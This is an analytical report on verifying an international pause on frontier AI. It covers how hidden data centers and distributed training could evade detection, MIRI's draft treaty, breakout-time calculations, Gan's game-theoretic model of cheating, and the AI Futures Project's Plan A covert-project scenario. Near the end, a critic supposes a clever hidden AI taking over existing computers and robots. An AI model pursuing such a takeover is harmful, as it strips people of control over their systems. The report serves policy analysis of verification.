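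Such a cluster would be hard to find once it was running. Its heat would usually disperse before reaching the surface, except in shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers to hear it, which would usually put them inside the suspect's territorial waters. The hum of its transformers would also resemble that of a wind farm or a ship.

Construction would be much easier to notice, as it was at Natanz and Fordow. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables required, and satellites can monitor the few shipyards able to build the capsules. Monitoring these ships would miss a cable laid before the agreement took effect, though repair visits might still expose the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is an unlikely choice because hiding a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial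 building would be easier.

### MIRI's agreement and the objection that states would cheat

Scher, Thiergart and Barnett did their work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers have also written the most detailed draft of a treaty to halt frontier AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need inspectors' approval.

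Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. The treaty text gives states 120 days to declare all of these clusters, but according to an appendix, the search for the smallest is expected to take up to two years. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data center, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

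The draft also has measures against breakout. Chips gathered in known places are easier to disable, and the coalition could cap chip production so that no party could build up a stock and then leave. Scher and colleagues accept that breakout time would be longer if states dismantled their chips and factories, but they want to keep the benefits of existing AI.

Critics object that a government could sign the treaty and carry on in secret. According to the draft, a covert project would have to get past many checks at once, including sales records, satellites, power data, interviews, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. If other states found the project, they could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt it by other means, and this threat should deter most governments from trying.

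Distributed training is the hardest case for this answer, because a cheat could spread its chips over clusters too small to require registration. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the first draft dealt with this poorly. It adds a rule that clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory must also be registered. By MIRI's estimate, this would nearly double the cheat's costs and require five times as many sites. Technicians would then have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any one technician could expose the network by reporting it.

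The full study behind this estimate, Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), is less reassuring. It found that clusters below the original registration limit could together exceed the treaty's limit on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. It warns that if the technique keeps scaling, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade, though it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier.

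The detection limits support MIRI's answer for large sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which agrees with Koopmanschap and Barten's figure. But a cluster of that size could exceed the treaty's training limit in little more than a day, and the treaty's registration limit applies to clusters over 600 times smaller. Scher and colleagues also rate methods for international verification. They rate satellites as only somewhat useful at 1,000 H100-equivalents and no use at 100, but sales records and whistleblowers as very useful even at 16.

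Sales records will be weakest for smuggled chips, which matter most. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is ten times the size of the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. A government can use its police and courts to find chips hidden by private owners, but these are little help to other countries if the government itself is cheating. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of the sales data.

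Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programs because chips and data centers are its only notable physical footprint. He ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. He suggests rewarding them on the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

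Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing. Hiding such a project would get easier as AI takes over more of the research. Inspectors could follow up a tip with a short-notice inspection, but Scher notes that although the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand one at any site, none ever has. Delays would also do more harm than in nuclear inspections, because the owner could use the time to move the chips.

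MIRI's answer is therefore convincing for chips made after the treaty takes effect, but much less so for chips already sold. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock of them would at least lose its value faster than hidden uranium. Whether a state could train a dangerous model before its hidden chips wore out depends on how many it had and how quickly its researchers could make better use of them.

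## Estimating how long a secret AI project would need, 2025 to 2026

Iran's negotiating partners could define breakout time because one bomb needs a roughly fixed amount of uranium. Nobody has agreed on how much compute a dangerous AI model needs, or even on which capability would make it dangerous. Breakout time for AI can therefore mean the time to finish one forbidden training run, to catch up with the leading developer, or to gain a decisive lead. The same hidden cluster might need two months to finish a large run but more than a decade to overtake everyone else.

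### The time for one training run

Dividing the compute a single training run needs by the speed of the cluster gives an estimate of how long the run would take. An H100 can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at a precision common in training. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

| Training run | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 500,000 |
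|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 6 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 58 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten thought verifiers could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a cluster would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty within three days, or in just over one day at full rated speed. It would take a month to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which the same cluster could perform in 61 days.

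A small secret cluster could violate a strict treaty almost at once, but it would now be far behind the frontier. Google's Omaha data center, with its 199,000 H100-equivalents, could perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need five and a half years to do the same. Epoch AI also estimated that an American national project investing $244 billion a year for three years could perform at most around 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in a 100-day run, which would take the hidden cluster about 950 years.

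Like the one-year figure for Iran, these time estimates leave out much of the work. A developer also needs compute for experiments and failed runs, and later to run the finished model.

Better algorithms shorten all these times. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. A capability that costs 10^27 FLOP today would take the 10,000-chip cluster 2.6 years if the run started a year from now, 11 months if it started in two years, and three and a half months if it started in three. The cheater would finish soonest by waiting about two years before training, for a total of just under three years instead of the eight needed if it started immediately.

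The same rate would undermine a fixed threshold. After three years, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, which is more compute than GPT-4 used. Finke (2026) accepts in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, because algorithms and data would keep improving. A treaty could lower its threshold every year, but it would then cover ever smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find. It could also restrict research, so that a secret project would have to discover more of the improvements itself.

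### Gan's model of catching up

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how long a secret program would take to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Gan imagines a leading country and a follower that both agree to pause. He uses "breakout" for the case where one of them secretly continues, which nuclear writers would call a sneakout.

The simplest version of the catch-up time is:

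T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

G is the gap in capability when the leader stops, and a is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research. The follower also learns from the leader's work, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. The gap therefore shrinks at a rate of a + δG at first, and more slowly as less remains to copy. The formula gives the month in which the gap reaches zero.

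Because copying slows down, a follower six months behind can need more than six months to catch up. Gan takes a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. These figures are consistent only if about 80 percent of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader. Nobody has measured this share, which would have to be 94 percent for a lag of four months and 58 percent for a lag of eight.

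To keep its lead, the leader must detect the cheating and restart its own program in less time than the follower needs to catch up, unless the pause is due to end sooner. Heinonen applied the same rule to Iran's enrichment plants.

In Gan's full model, a secret program that starts later in the pause needs less time to catch up with the leader. Compute doubles every six months even while both countries comply, and research speed grows with the square root of compute. The leader's capability stays frozen, so a later program has more computing power to close the same gap. The catch-up time falls from 12 months for a program that starts when the pause does to 8.61 months for one that starts a year later and 5.74 months for one that starts two years later. An alarm ten months after the cheating began would come early enough if the cheating started with the pause, but too late if it started a year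 in.

Gan's condition for monitoring to deter cheating is m ≥ ξ/w, where m is the rate at which monitoring would expose a cheat, in findings per month, w is the response window in months, and ξ measures the temptation to cheat. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. A cheat caught within the window also gets 1.0. The chance of catching a cheat in that time is 1 − e^(−mw), so the chance of escape is e^(−mw). Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of escape is no more than (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0). Taking logarithms gives ξ = ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.

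With a 12-month window, the required rate is 0.032 findings per month, which gives only a 32 percent chance of detection in time. A government that cheats then has a 32 percent chance of a payoff of 1.0 and a 68 percent chance of 3.2, so its expected payoff is 2.5, the same as it would get by complying. That is enough to deter a government that reasons this way, but one that cheats anyway will succeed about two times in three.

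Monitoring also costs money. In the example, each country pays 27 for each finding per month, and its gain from restraint over racing is 1.5, so neither will pay for more than 0.056 findings per month. Even at the start of the pause, this rate would have only a 49 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. It deters cheating as long as the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time drops below that at month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

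The date of 18.9 months is far less precise than it looks. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and does not present the date as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Halving the monitoring cost moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Either a two-month delay in restarting the leader's program or compute that doubles every three months brings the date forward to month 10.9. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, the agreement could last until month 25.5.

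The assumed risk of catastrophe also matters, and in the underlying scenario it is 80 percent for an immediate race. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

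Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. If the two were equal in capability, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once, so Gan estimates how long it would take to gain a decisive lead, using several thresholds for "decisive". If a lead becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the agreement holds until month 12.4, but if six months' worth is enough, it never holds.

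In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Gan's dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for example because a country could use it against its rival before month 39.6.

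A larger problem with applying the model to hidden data centers is that it treats the secret advance as the follower's whole national program running at full speed on a growing supply of compute. Hiding that would require deceiving inspectors at declared data centers on a huge scale or leaving most of the country's chips undeclared. If chip accounting cut a covert project off from new chips, its compute would stop growing, and the main reason for the shrinking window would disappear.

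### Plan A and its covert project

The AI Futures Project imagines a much smaller secret program. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the group proposes delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents the proposal, Plan A, as a year-by-year story and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can audit, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

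In one branch of the story, China cheats with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's AI compute. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. The *Compute Forecast* for the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, projected 100 million worldwide by December 2027, so the 2029 total fits the growth projected there.

The hidden share could be larger. The group's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the figure in the story, before any allowance for later detection. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between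 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, most likely about 660,000. Many of those chips will be worn out or outdated by 2029, but diversion on the assumed scale has already happened.

To win, the covert project must stay hidden and progress fast enough. AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10 percent in this scenario, so it thinks China would be better off not trying. It expects that by 2040 the other parties, using lie detectors and new ways of auditing AI without exposing secrets, would be very confident that no covert project exists. Without these tools, it still thinks a project of this size would very likely be found, but it is less sure.

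A secret project would progress slowly because it would have few chips. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, reports that even a project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. One reader asked why it would take that long when, in the scenario, an open race reaches superintelligence about a year after the pause takes hold. The authors replied that compute drives progress and the covert project has very little of it.

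Gan's square-root rule offers a rough check on that reply. The covert project has about 1/200 of the compute the rest of the world devotes to AI research, so it would work at about 1/14 of the speed and take 14 years to make a year's progress. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents it would take about eight years, and with 1.4 percent of the world's compute about six. These estimates leave out chips that fail and ideas that leak from legal research. They make the reply plausible for the project in the story, but a decade looks optimistic for the larger projects that the paper's own supplement allows.

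A slow project also gives investigators more time to find it. Monitoring with a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in Gan's 12-month window would have a 98 percent chance of catching a project that needed ten years, if the chance of discovery stayed the same each year. Much of the apparent conflict between Gan's short-lived agreement and Plan A's long one comes from their different assumptions about the size of the secret program.

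### The dispute over Plan A

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that compute will remain the bottleneck. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict publication of AI research. Plan A would instead require companies to make their research public, so a covert project could read nearly all of it.

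As a partial answer, Plan A would have regulators slow algorithmic progress and let AI improve mainly through larger training runs, because a covert project can copy an idea but not a data center. Its authors also think companies would have less reason to look for new algorithms if they had to share them. They saw some merit in restricting publication, but worried that it would leave the public less able to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy could make matters worse, because if only the US and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

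It is doubtful that regulators could slow algorithmic progress enough. One critic thought governments could slow it by half at most. He imagined a small American agency trying to work out whether an Indian company's harmless-looking improvement had made its model smarter, while rivals copied the improvement and diplomats argued about other things. He would rather dismantle the chip supply chain, because governments can control physical objects more easily than ideas.

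AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make a small covert project more dangerous. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips gives its owners little advantage when legal AI is widespread, but if the world had given up advanced chips, they might improve their algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold by 2040 and be a few years from automating AI research.

The critic was less worried. He thought spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of finding the project, and that most of its chips would fail after about five years. Even a successful project would have to build robots and weapons in plain view, whereas under Plan A a clever hidden AI could take over computers and robots that already existed. This last point is a good one because it changes what counts as a decisive lead. A covert project has less to build for itself when the rest of the world has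 more AI and automation.

Another objection, from a reader of AI Futures Project's blog, is that China might cheat even with poor odds, because Plan A would slow the United States whether or not the covert project succeeded. But China would also get that benefit by complying, and a discovered project could end the deal. The objection works only if the penalty for getting caught is small. It's a reason to expect more attempts than the authors do, but not more successes.

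The team calls its estimates very uncertain, and its members had different intuitions about covert projects. It also thinks such projects would be much more worrying if the deal came later. In the story, the deal starts about a year before AI can automate the coding work of AI research. A covert project that began after that point would have far more capable tools and less left to do.

### Leaving openly

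A country that openly leaves an agreement doesn't need to hide its work, so the time it needs depends on the computing power of its declared data centers. By the arithmetic above, the Omaha site could pass 10^24 FLOP in three and a half hours and 10^27 in under five months. Notice periods give other parties some warning. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and Finke recommends four for an AI agreement.

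Finke bases that figure on how fast a country outside the agreement could catch up if it had already bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and was starting to build a data center for them. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data center so far is about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12. Members that gave notice when the work began could resume development before that country was ready. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

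The calculation does not cover a member that already has a large data center and prepares its training run before giving notice. Plan A increases this danger because it adds chips throughout the agreement, and a departing country could use all of them for forbidden research. The AI Futures Project proposes giving each side a way to disable the other's new data centers. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's data centers, or the United States could build its data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's sites without attacking the other's territory.
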